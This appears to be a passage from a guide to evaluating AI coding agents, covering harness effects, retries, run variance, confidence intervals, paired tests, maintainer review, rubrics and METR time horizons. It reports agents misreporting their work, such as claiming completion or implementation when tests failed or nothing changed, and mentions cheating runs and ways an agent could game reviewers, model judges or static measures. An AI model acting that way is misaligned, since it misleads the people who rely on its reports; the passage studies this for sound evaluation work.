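| Harness | Name, version, tools and prompt |
| Effort | The setting that controls how much the model reasons |
| Budget | Limits on time, tokens, turns and cost, and what happens when a run reaches one |
| Hardware | Guaranteed memory and processors, and the limit at which a container stops |
| Retries | Runs per task, and the rule for repeating one |
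| Crashes | How many there were, and whether they count as failures |

The harness needs a version number because developers keep changing it. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) compared 35 successive releases of one harness, Qwen Code. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found three entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard that combined Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the same harness at different dates. The entries solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks. Only 46% of the leaderboard's entries named a single model in a usable form.

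How a benchmark grades runs that reach the time limit can matter as much as the limit itself. Dan and colleagues gave each SWE-Bench Pro V2 task 50 minutes and graded whatever patch existed at the deadline. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the limit in 78 runs, and 65 of them passed. If those 65 had counted as failures, its score would have been about 85% instead of 94.9%.

Crashes raise a similar problem, because excluding crashed runs gives a higher score than counting them as failures. The evaluator should decide how to handle crashes before seeing the results. It makes sense to repeat a run if the evaluator's machine failed, and to count it as a failure if the agent used up its budget.

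Repeating only failed runs inflates a score. An agent that solves a task half the time will pass 75% of the time if every failure gets a second try. In a study of harnesses on V2, Dan and colleagues repeated runs that had hit the time limit or crashed without passing. They applied the same rule to every system, but a slow system reaches the limit more often, so it gets more retries.

### Memory limits

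Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment that ran one Claude model with one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and varied only the computing resources. At the strictest of six settings, a container stopped as soon as it exceeded the recommended memory, and 5.8% of runs failed because of infrastructure errors. Tripling the allowance cut these errors to 2.1% but hardly changed the score, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway.

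Removing the limits cut the errors by another 1.6 points and raised the score by almost 4 points. The agent could now use methods that need a lot of memory. In one statistics task, some models begin by installing large data-science libraries, which uses up a small memory allowance before they write any code. Others write the mathematics themselves and can pass under either limit. The score was 6 points higher without limits than at the strictest setting.

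The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends setting the limit high enough to prevent accidental crashes but not so high that it changes the score. Terminal-Bench adopted this method for version 4.0 and gave every task eight hours, a time limit that leading models rarely reach. Anthropic also recommends doubting leads of less than 3 points unless the setups are known to match.

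### Three models in three harnesses

Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models on all 642 V2 tasks in three harnesses. The mini-swe-agent harness offers only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files, and don't have this time limit.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 points |
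| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 points |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 points |

For GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, only one of the six comparisons between harnesses showed a difference that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. With six comparisons, one such result could easily be due to chance. Inkling did far too poorly in Pi for chance to explain it. The harness also affected token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent.

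The researchers then divided up the variance of the individual pass-or-fail results by source. The task accounted for about 32%, the model for 2.7% and the harness for 0.3%. Another 0.4% came from some models suiting some harnesses better than others. The researchers call the remaining 65% task-by-run variation. Each combination of model and harness had only one counted attempt per task, so this variation probably includes models' lasting strengths on particular tasks as well as luck.

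The choice of harness can reorder a leaderboard even if it accounts for only 0.3% of the variance in single results. Those results vary widely because each is either 0 or 1. With an average pass rate of 93.9%, their variance is 0.939 × 0.061 ≈ 0.057. The harness's share of that is about 0.00017, which gives a standard deviation of 0.013, or 1.3 points of score. The three harnesses' average scores ranged from 92.2% to 95.2%. On V2's main leaderboard, third and seventh place are only 2.6 points apart.

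The large share attributed to tasks does not affect the ranking in this way, because every system faces the same tasks. Much of the random variation between runs also averages out over the 642 tasks. The harness, however, affects a system's whole score. Kimi K3 leads GLM-5.3 by 1.9 points in mini-swe-agent and trails it by 0.6 points in Pi, though the 0.6-point gap is only four tasks.

Harnesses have made much more difference elsewhere. Gorinova and colleagues reported a 21.8-point range across harnesses for Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench. V2 may understate the harness's effect because a system that solves 96% of the tasks has little room to improve. Liu and colleagues found that some pairs of harnesses swapped order when the model changed, so an evaluator can't correct for a harness by adding a fixed number of points.

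### The same system, run again

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified, each in two harnesses and at two temperatures (the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words). They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. Depending on the combination, the best run scored 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points higher than the worst.

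Runs still varied at a temperature of zero, which should in theory remove the randomness. This was partly due to small rounding differences in the software that runs the models. In two runs on a Django task at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens. One run then searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. The other searched the whole folder and passed.

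The median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. To detect a real 2-point difference four times out of five, at the usual 5% threshold, an evaluator would need

*n* = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × 1.5 / 2)² ≈ 9

runs of each system. A 1-point difference would take 36. These figures apply only to differences on the same 500 tasks, since no number of repeats can show that a lead would hold on other tasks.

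An agent's score can vary between runs without changing its rank. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a set of tasks about making programs faster, reports three runs for each of eight agents. Hy4-Preview scored from 32.7% to 40.2% but came first every time, while some agents with scores close to each other swapped places. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard requires at least five attempts per task, according to *DeltaSelect* (2026).

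### One success in several tries, or success every time

Repeated runs also let an evaluator measure reliability. Suppose an agent attempts a task *m* times and succeeds *c* times. The evaluator averages one of these quantities over all the tasks:

- pass rate: *c*/*m*
- success in at least one of *k* tries, written pass@*k*: 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*)/C(*m*, *k*)
- success in all *k* tries, written pass^*k*: C(*c*, *k*)/C(*m*, *k*)

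Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, and is zero if *b* is larger than *a*. In this invented example, two agents attempt 100 tasks four times each, and *k* is 2:

| Agent | Pass rate | At least one of two | Both of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A always solves 60 tasks and never solves the other 40 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B solves every task in two of its four tries | 50% | 83.3% | 16.7% |

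There are six ways to choose two of B's four tries. One pair contains two failures and one contains two successes, so B succeeds at least once in 5/6 of cases and twice in 1/6. Agent B is better if a programmer or a good set of tests can pick out the patch that works. Agent A is better for work that nobody will check, where B's higher chance of at least one success has little practical value.

Real agents can show wide gaps too. With one of the two harnesses, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on a single try. It would solve 52.9% of them at least once in five tries, but only 15.5% in all five.

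### The interval around one score

A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the pass rate a system would have on a very large supply of similar tasks. For a share *p* of *n* tasks, the Wilson interval is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 80% on 500 tasks, this becomes

(0.8038 ± 1.96 × 0.0180) / 1.0077,

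or 76.3% to 83.3%.

The simpler formula *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) gives 76.5% to 83.5%, so the choice of formula hardly matters here, but it does matter for small benchmarks and for scores near 0 or 100%. If a system solved all 642 V2 tasks, the simple interval would have no width, while Wilson's would run from 99.4% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports that, in simulations with 100 questions, simple intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

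These intervals account for the choice of tasks and random variation between runs, but not for differences in hardware or harness, or for broken tasks. In Buchanan, Linderman and Re's *Benchmarks as Software*, repairing broken tasks raised scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by up to 12 points.

More runs of the same tasks narrow the interval only a little. With *R* runs of each of *N* tasks, the variance of the score is

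(σ² + μ/*R*)/*N*,

where σ² is the variance between tasks in the system's chance of success, and μ is the average variance between runs of one task. Repeating runs reduces only the second part. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 short LeetCode problems. On average, about 80% of the problems had five passes or five failures, so even unlimited repeats would narrow the typical model's interval by only 14%. Agents' results can vary more. A rough calculation from Bjarnason and colleagues' figures gives 14% for Devstral-2 in one harness and 29% for DeepSWE-preview in the other.

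Zhou and colleagues found that treating five runs of 99 problems as 495 independent tests makes the uncertainty interval about half as wide as it should be for predicting results on new problems. Repeated runs can still be worth paying for when new tasks are expensive to create. If a new task takes $400 of engineers' time and a run costs $3, their formula gives about six runs per task, though that estimate relies on variances from LeetCode.

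Tasks from the same repository aren't fully independent either, because an agent that understands one Django task will probably do well on others. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, allows for this by enlarging the standard error:

SE² = SE₀² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*s*<sub>i</sub> − *s̄*)(*s*<sub>j</sub> − *s̄*).

Here SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, *s*<sub>i</sub> is the result on task *i*, and *s̄* is the average. The sum runs over every ordered pair of different tasks from the same repository, and it grows when an agent does consistently well in some repositories and badly in others.

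Django supplies 46.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) reports an agent that solved 374 of the 500 tasks, or 74.8%, with a Wilson interval of 70.8% to 78.4%. Resampling whole repositories instead of single tasks widened the interval to 67.0% to 79.8%, which is about as wide as an ordinary interval from 175 independent tasks. Even the wider interval is approximate, because the benchmark has only 12 repositories.

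### Comparing two systems on the same tasks

When two systems attempt the same tasks, only the tasks that exactly one of them solves help show which is better. Suppose that, out of 500 tasks, 30 are solved only by A and 20 only by B. A leads by 10 tasks, or 2 percentage points. If the systems were equally good, each of those 50 tasks would be equally likely to be solved by A or by B. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 20, in either direction, would then be about 20%. This calculation is called an exact McNemar test. A would need a split of at least 33 to 17 to get below the usual 5% threshold.

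The 95% interval for A's lead runs from about −0.8 to 4.8 points. If both systems scored around 80% and the evaluator ignored the pairing, the margin would be about 5 points instead of 2.8. Publishing the result of every task lets readers use the more precise paired method.

Liu and colleagues applied the test to the top 30 entries on SWE-bench Verified and could not distinguish between the entries in any of the 29 pairs adjacent in rank. The top ten all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51. Removing the tasks on which the top 20 agreed would widen the spread of the 30 scores from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but it would add no evidence, because those tasks don't affect the paired test.

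Entries further apart were easier to distinguish. Of the 435 pairs among the top 30, 194 differed significantly, and 41 still did after a correction for the number of comparisons. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest publishing tiers instead of exact ranks. Systems in the same tier aren't necessarily equal, since a small real difference can go undetected.

Percentages on small task sets can make a lead look larger than it is. On V2's Hard split, which has 51 tasks, Opus 5 scored 98.0% (50 tasks) and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 92.2% (47 tasks), so the 5.8-point lead is three tasks. Even if Opus 5 solved every task that Fable 5.1 did, plus three more, the lead could be due to chance. If two equally good systems differed on three tasks, one of them would solve all three a quarter of the time.

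The same split shows a real difference between GPT-6 Astra, which solved 46 tasks, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which solved 30. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time, however many tasks both models solved. But the tasks are not a random sample, because a task qualified for the split only if at least two of five model families had failed it. This puts the families whose failures decided the selection at a disadvantage.

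### How many tasks a difference requires

The number of tasks depends on the size of the real difference, δ, and on how often the systems disagree. If exactly one of them solves a share *d* of the tasks, the formula in Kotawala's *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) becomes

*N* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*d* − δ²)/δ².

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% threshold:

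| Real difference | Tasks needed if the systems disagree on 10% | Tasks needed if they disagree on 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 310 | 620 |
| 3 points | 860 | 1,740 |
| 2 points | 1,950 | 3,920 |
| 1 point | 7,840 | 15,690 |

Neighbouring entries in Liu and colleagues' top 30 typically disagreed on about 12% of the tasks. A 500-task benchmark can therefore detect a 5-point difference between such systems fairly reliably, but not a 2-point difference. Accounting for the clustering of tasks by repository can increase the number of tasks needed, unless one system's lead is similar in every repository. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) found a 13-point difference between two setups of Qwen3.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, with the same setup ahead in all 11 repositories.

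Many sample-size calculators are designed for systems tested on separate tasks, so they can give the wrong number when every system runs the same tasks. Kotawala found that a common way of adapting their output to these paired results gives only half the correct number of tasks. In one example, applying this method to the output of two popular calculators gave 515 tasks, when the correct number was 1,028.

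Repeated runs help more in a paired comparison than with a single score. When both systems attempt the same tasks, much of the variation in difficulty cancels out, so luck in individual runs makes up more of the remaining variation. In a hypothetical example by Miller with 198 questions, going from one run to ten reduced the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. With single runs on 75 private tasks, a company comparing two systems that disagree on 20% of them could reliably detect only a difference of about 14 points or more. If the scores were closer than that, the company would do better to repeat the runs before choosing, or to choose the cheaper system.

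## Grading the code as a maintainer would

A pass rate measures only how often an agent's patches pass the tests. A maintainer reviewing a pull request also considers whether the code is readable, fits the project, has side effects and will be easy to change later. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to send every warning in a C++ program through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and wrote the other lines directly to the error stream. The program prints the same text either way, so a test of its current output can't catch the difference. But if a maintainer later changes the function to write to a file, only the first line will go there.

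### Four maintainers and 296 patches

In March 2026, METR published a study of how often maintainers would merge patches that pass SWE-bench Verified. METR recruited two maintainers of scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one of Sphinx and one of pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for their own projects, 265 of which had passed the hidden tests. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

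The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason. They weren't told whether a human or an AI had written each patch. The projects' usual automatic checks could not run on the old snapshots, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed an automated grader. To make allowances for the agents, METR also deleted leftover debugging files and asked the maintainers not to require new tests.

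Reviewers can also reject good work. METR measured how often this happens by including 47 of the original human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of them, so METR divided each agent's merge rate by 0.68. An agent with a merge rate of 34% would get a corrected rate of 50%.

The average gap between the test scores and the merge rates was 34.9 points before the correction and 24.2 points after it. Those two figures imply these averages for the five models:

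| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed according to the tests | | 57.6% |
| Tasks with a patch the maintainers would merge | 57.6 − 34.9 | 22.7% |
| Corrected merge rate | 22.7 / 0.68 | 33.4% |
| Corrected gap | 57.6 − 33.4 | 24.2 points |

The correction assumes that maintainers reject good agent patches as often as they rejected the merged human ones. It also depends on only 47 patches. The 95% Wilson interval for the acceptance rate runs from about 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between 15 and 29 points, still large at the low end. METR's published standard error of 2.7 points leaves out this uncertainty.

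METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would reject. It checked this assumption on 27 tasks and found one where the tests had rejected a valid patch. The sample was small and not random, and Aggarwal and Hu flagged a much larger share of Verified tasks as having overly strict tests, so the true gap may be somewhat smaller.

The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so the difference could come from that reviewer's standards.

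### Why maintainers rejected passing patches

Some of the rejected patches passed the hidden tests but didn't fix the reported problem or broke other code. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's standards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tasks than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its patches didn't work. On many tasks where earlier patches had failed the tests, Claude Opus 4's patches failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was much worse than that of the Anthropic models.

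The agents in METR's study had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review, as the author of Django's username fix did. METR therefore does not conclude that agents can't write mergeable code, and it expects that better prompting could remove many of the complaints about quality. The study also used only one harness, and its newest model dates from 2025.

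It provides little evidence about whether the gap is growing. Merge rates rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year, but among models that were the best available at their release, the difference was 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1.

Nobody appears to have repeated the study with maintainers and 2026 models. The closest substitute is Senior SWE-Bench, from the data company Snorkel AI, which reports a basic solve rate and a "tasteful" one. The tasteful rate adds a model judge's verdict on taste and the design preferences in each task's rubric, a written list of grading criteria. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, gives these results:

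| Model | Basic solve rate | Tasteful solve rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% | 40.9 points |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% | 17.4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% | 14.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% | 22.1 points |

GPT-5.5 drops from first place to last, which fits METR's finding about GPT-5. But the size of these gaps depends on how closely the judge and rubrics match what maintainers want.

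### Agents that extend their own code

A benchmark can test how hard code is to change by making the agent change its own code repeatedly, while a reviewer can only predict it. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) does this with 36 problems that have 196 stages in total. In one problem, the agent builds a program that searches Python files, then adds support for other languages, searching by code structure, and automatic corrections. An agent that builds Python's rules into every function at the start will have to rewrite much of the program later. The instructions specify only the program's external behavior, so the agent chooses the design, and it never sees the tests.

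The benchmark also measures the code itself. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion is the share of the program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. Each function *f* has a mass of

mass(*f*) = CC(*f*) × √lines(*f*),

where CC is cyclomatic complexity, roughly the number of decision points plus one. Erosion is the mass of all functions with a CC above 10, divided by the total mass. Suppose a program has one function with a CC of 18 and 100 lines, and nine with a CC of 4 and 25 lines. The large function has a mass of 180 and the small ones have 20 each, so erosion is 180/360, or 50%.

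None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of the stages. Erosion rose during 77% of the runs, and verbosity during 75.5%. In one run by Claude Opus 4.7, a program's main function grew from 38 lines to 240, with seven nearly identical blocks for reading seven options.

The low pass rates may partly reflect unfair tests. Each stage repeats the earlier stages' tests, so one unfair test can make a model fail every later stage too. Without the repeated tests, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of the stages, and its pass rate on tests of explicitly stated behaviour was 66.8%. Newer models have hardly improved on the strict measure. On Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra scores 16.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 14.3%.

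Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 human-maintained Python repositories. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in the repositories, and verbosity averaged 0.44 and 0.19. The verbosity comparison is biased against agents because the researchers based many of the 137 patterns on wasteful code that agents write. They also found that agents' code gets worse several times faster than the repositories' code, but they measured agents by stages, which add whole features, and repositories by single commits (saved changes), which may be tiny.

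Higher erosion doesn't prove that maintenance will take more work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) looked for extra repair work at one company. Within a week of merging an AI-written pull request, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug-fix pull request in the same repository than after merging other pull requests. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, so they may just have been busier. The study calls this result suggestive because it could not link fixes to the code they repaired.

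### Hours of work at every step

The steps in *Multi-step SWE* are much larger, and Zeng and colleagues give agents two to four hours for each. Each of the 69 tasks has 5 to 15 steps, and the agent starts every new step from the code it left at the previous one. One task is to write an interpreter for the programming language Lua 5.1 in Java, then upgrade it version by version to 5.5. Version 5.3 changes how numbers work, so the agent has to revise old behaviour as well as add to it. Official specifications and test suites define most of the requirements, which reduces the risk of unfair tests.

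Claude Opus 5.5 had the best results of nine models, passing 56.8% of the steps but completing every step in only 18.5% of its runs. There were 38 tasks that no model completed. Claude's failures must be concentrated in certain runs, because if each step were equally likely to fail, independently of the others, it would complete an eight-step task only about 1% of the time (0.568^8). Across all models, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a pass and 14.1% of those that followed a failure.

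Bad early code could cause this pattern, but so could tasks that are difficult throughout. Zeng and colleagues plan to separate the two by starting agents from a correct solution to the earlier steps. Lack of time was seldom the problem, since only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the limit. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no shortcomings. Many agents had checked their work only with tests they had written themselves, so the tests contained the same misreadings of the specification.

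### Taking over another agent's work

Developers also ask agents to continue work that somebody else has started. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Residual*, collected 198 unsuccessful attempts at DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench tasks that another agent had submitted as complete. Five new agents received the original request and the altered code or machine, with no mention of the earlier attempt. They also tried the same tasks from a clean start. These are the results for DeepSWE:

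| Model | Clean start | Inherited work |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% |
| Kimi K2.8 Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% |

Every model did worse with the inherited work, even though the typical inherited DeepSWE attempt already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests. Qwen went from last place to second. On Terminal-Bench, scores fell by 20.6 to 34.9 points.

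Li and colleagues blame what they call acceptance bias, in which agents treat the earlier work as the definition of the job. No agent discarded that work and started again. When the reference solution changed a file that the earlier agent had left alone, the new agents changed it in 40–48% of their clean runs but only 7–15% of the runs that began with earlier work. In one task, Gemini looked over an inherited encryption package, ran its tests and submitted it without changing a file, but reported that it had implemented the package. The submission still failed eleven hidden tests that Gemini had passed when it started clean.

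These losses are probably larger than in an ordinary handover, because Li and colleagues kept only attempts that looked finished but were wrong. The experiment also did not test warning the agent to check the existing work, as a developer might. But *Multi-step SWE* found that agents do submit faulty work as complete, so the situation is realistic.

### Human reviewers

Having maintainers review a patch is the most direct way to find out whether they would merge it, but it is expensive. If each review takes 20 minutes and a maintainer's time costs $100 an hour, reviewing 500 patches from one system costs about $17,000, and the next system's patches have to be reviewed too.

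Reviewers also disagree. METR's 68% acceptance rate shows how far a maintainer's verdict can differ from a project's earlier decision. METR split the scikit-learn patches between its two reviewers, so it did not measure how often two maintainers agree about the same patch. An evaluator can measure agreement by giving some patches to both reviewers.

Reviewers should not know who wrote the code. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of reviewers, 146 people rated AI-generated refactoring (reorganising code without changing its behaviour) lower than human refactoring, and only 21 rated it higher. For added tests, 81 rated the AI's work lower and 39 rated it higher. Blinding is imperfect, though, because maintainers may recognise an AI's style or remember a human patch.

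Records of real merge decisions are easier to collect but harder to interpret. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers closed most of the pull requests they marked as AI slop without giving a reason. Acceptance doesn't prove quality either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that most of the tests merged with agents' fixes for slow code also passed on the unfixed code, so those tests could not show that the fixes worked.

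An agent could win over reviewers by writing a confident summary or by making an incomplete change look small and tidy. Evaluators can reduce this risk by hiding the agent's summary and letting reviewers run the code.

### Written rubrics

A rubric lets maintainers set out their standards once, and evaluators then apply them to every system. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built FrontierCode with 150 tasks written by maintainers of 36 projects, who spent more than 40 hours on each task. Some rubric criteria are blockers, which a patch must meet to score above zero. The rest, such as readability, add to the score according to their weight.

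Ordinary tests check behaviour, a program checks how much code the patch touches, and a model judges style. The agent's own tests must fail on the original code, which shows that they respond to the change. When a valid solution uses different names from the reference patch, a model adapts the tests to fit. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* adds that runs also score zero if the agent consulted a source containing the solution.

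Claude Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 leads the harder October version with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. That version puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing the same bug in a second place that the request doesn't mention. This is a realistic expectation, but a test for it can be hard to distinguish from an unfair one, like the test for sympy-18199, which checked for unreported faults.

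Lu and colleagues claim 81% fewer misclassifications than other leading benchmarks, though elsewhere they describe the 81% as a reduction in false positives compared with SWE-Bench Pro. Neither claim shows how often two maintainers would write similar rubrics or grade a patch the same way. In *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark for software documentation, some maintainers emphasised style and another emphasised how information was organised, so a rubric written by one maintainer partly measures that person's taste.

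An agent can meet a criterion without serving its purpose. FrontierCode requires an agent's tests to fail on the old code, but a test that only loads a newly added function meets this requirement without checking what the function does. Cognition tries each rubric on deliberately bad solutions and valid alternatives, as careful designers do with hidden tests. The task's author also writes four solutions of different quality to check that the scores distinguish them.

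### Model reviewers

A model can both write the rubric and apply it. The template in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) specifies 13 to 26 criteria covering the scope of the edits, their fit to the request, signs of cheating and the intended behaviour. Another model can then grade patches without running them, so the main cost is the tokens it reads. By comparison, a maintainer needed 30 to 60 minutes to write one rubric for *DoGBench*. In that study, generated rubrics and maintainers' rubrics gave similar results overall, but the study covered documentation, and the agreement may not hold for code.

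Repeated grading by one model shows only whether the model is consistent, so evaluators need to compare its decisions with those of maintainers. An agent could get a better grade from a model judge by adding comments that praise the code's design or by imitating a style the judge favors. Removing comments before grading would prevent some of this but would also hide useful documentation.

### Static code measures

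Programs that measure code without running it cost almost nothing and give the same results every time, but their results may not match a maintainer's opinion. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects merged 73.5% of the AI agents' pull requests in its sample, including many that introduced new warnings from Pylint, a program that checks Python code for errors and poor style.

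Static measures are also easy to satisfy without improving the code. In the invented program above, splitting the large function into two arbitrary halves, with complexities of 9 and 10, would reduce erosion from 50% to zero. The code might be harder to follow, because a reader would have to move between the halves.

In *SlopCodeBench*, an instruction to avoid common kinds of bad code lowered GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. But the share of stages at which the model passed every test fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. Code that was cleaner by these measures did not make later stages easier to complete. Static measures are therefore better for finding patches that need a closer look than for ranking systems.

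A team that can't afford to have maintainers review every passing patch could have a model review them all and ask maintainers to review a random 100, mixed with 50 merged human patches. At 20 minutes each, the 150 reviews would take 50 hours and cost $5,000. The team could use the maintainers' decisions on the 100 patches to correct the model's acceptance rate, with the same formula as for a cheating judge. It could use their decisions on the human patches to estimate how often they reject work that a project had already accepted.

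## Comparing benchmark scores with results in real work

A patch that a maintainer would merge may still have taken a developer longer to get from an agent than to write by hand. Evaluators need evidence from outside the benchmark to find out whether agents save work and whether a higher score means they save more. They have measured tasks by the human time or money required, run randomised trials with developers, and counted what companies and open-source projects produce.

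### Converting pass rates into hours

METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability as a length of human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined the 50% horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

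METR starts by paying people to do the tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they have about five years' experience on average, generally get the same instructions as the agent, and work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of 1, 2 and 4 hours give 2 hours (the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4). If there are no reliable times, METR uses an estimate. An agent then attempts every task several times, and METR fits the curve

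*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>),

where *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose the fit gives *h* = 8 hours and β = 0.5. For an 8-hour task, *t*/*h* is 1 and *p* is 50%. For a 2-hour task, (2/8)<sup>0.5</sup> is 0.5, so *p* = 1/1.5, or 67%. The length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time is

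*h* × (1/4)<sup>1/β</sup> = 8 × (1/4)² = 0.5 hours.

An agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours can therefore fail one in five half-hour tasks. If β were 1 and the 50% horizon stayed the same, the 80% horizon would be two hours instead of half an hour.

Because METR fits one curve to all the tasks, failures on easy tasks can change the result for hard ones. In March 2026, METR altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model counted as passing every task shorter than 15 minutes. This change made the curve steeper, which lowered the model's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

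### How reliable the horizons are

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

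The update added much longer tasks because METR could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with the previous set. Only 31 of that set's 228 tasks were at least eight hours long, and METR had measured human completion times for just five of those.

Even measured human times are imprecise. METR's March analysis suggests that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts would raise them by 28–47%.

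The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If all the task lengths are double their true values, every model's horizon is doubled too, and the growth rate stays the same. The trend is therefore better supported than any single horizon, unless the errors differ between short and long tasks.

Even if time horizons double at a steady rate, models may not be improving by equal steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

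A developer could also raise a horizon by training on the right kind of task. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the original set had only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, the range in which the leading models were improving during 2025. A few tasks can change a horizon considerably. Leaving out the public tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from almost 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done so well on a few public AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR considers the results legitimate.

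Cheating can have a much larger effect. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR calculated the horizon under three rules:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the cheating runs left several of the most informative long tasks with no data, so there was little to constrain the curve at long task lengths. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

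### Checking the horizon against a company's own work

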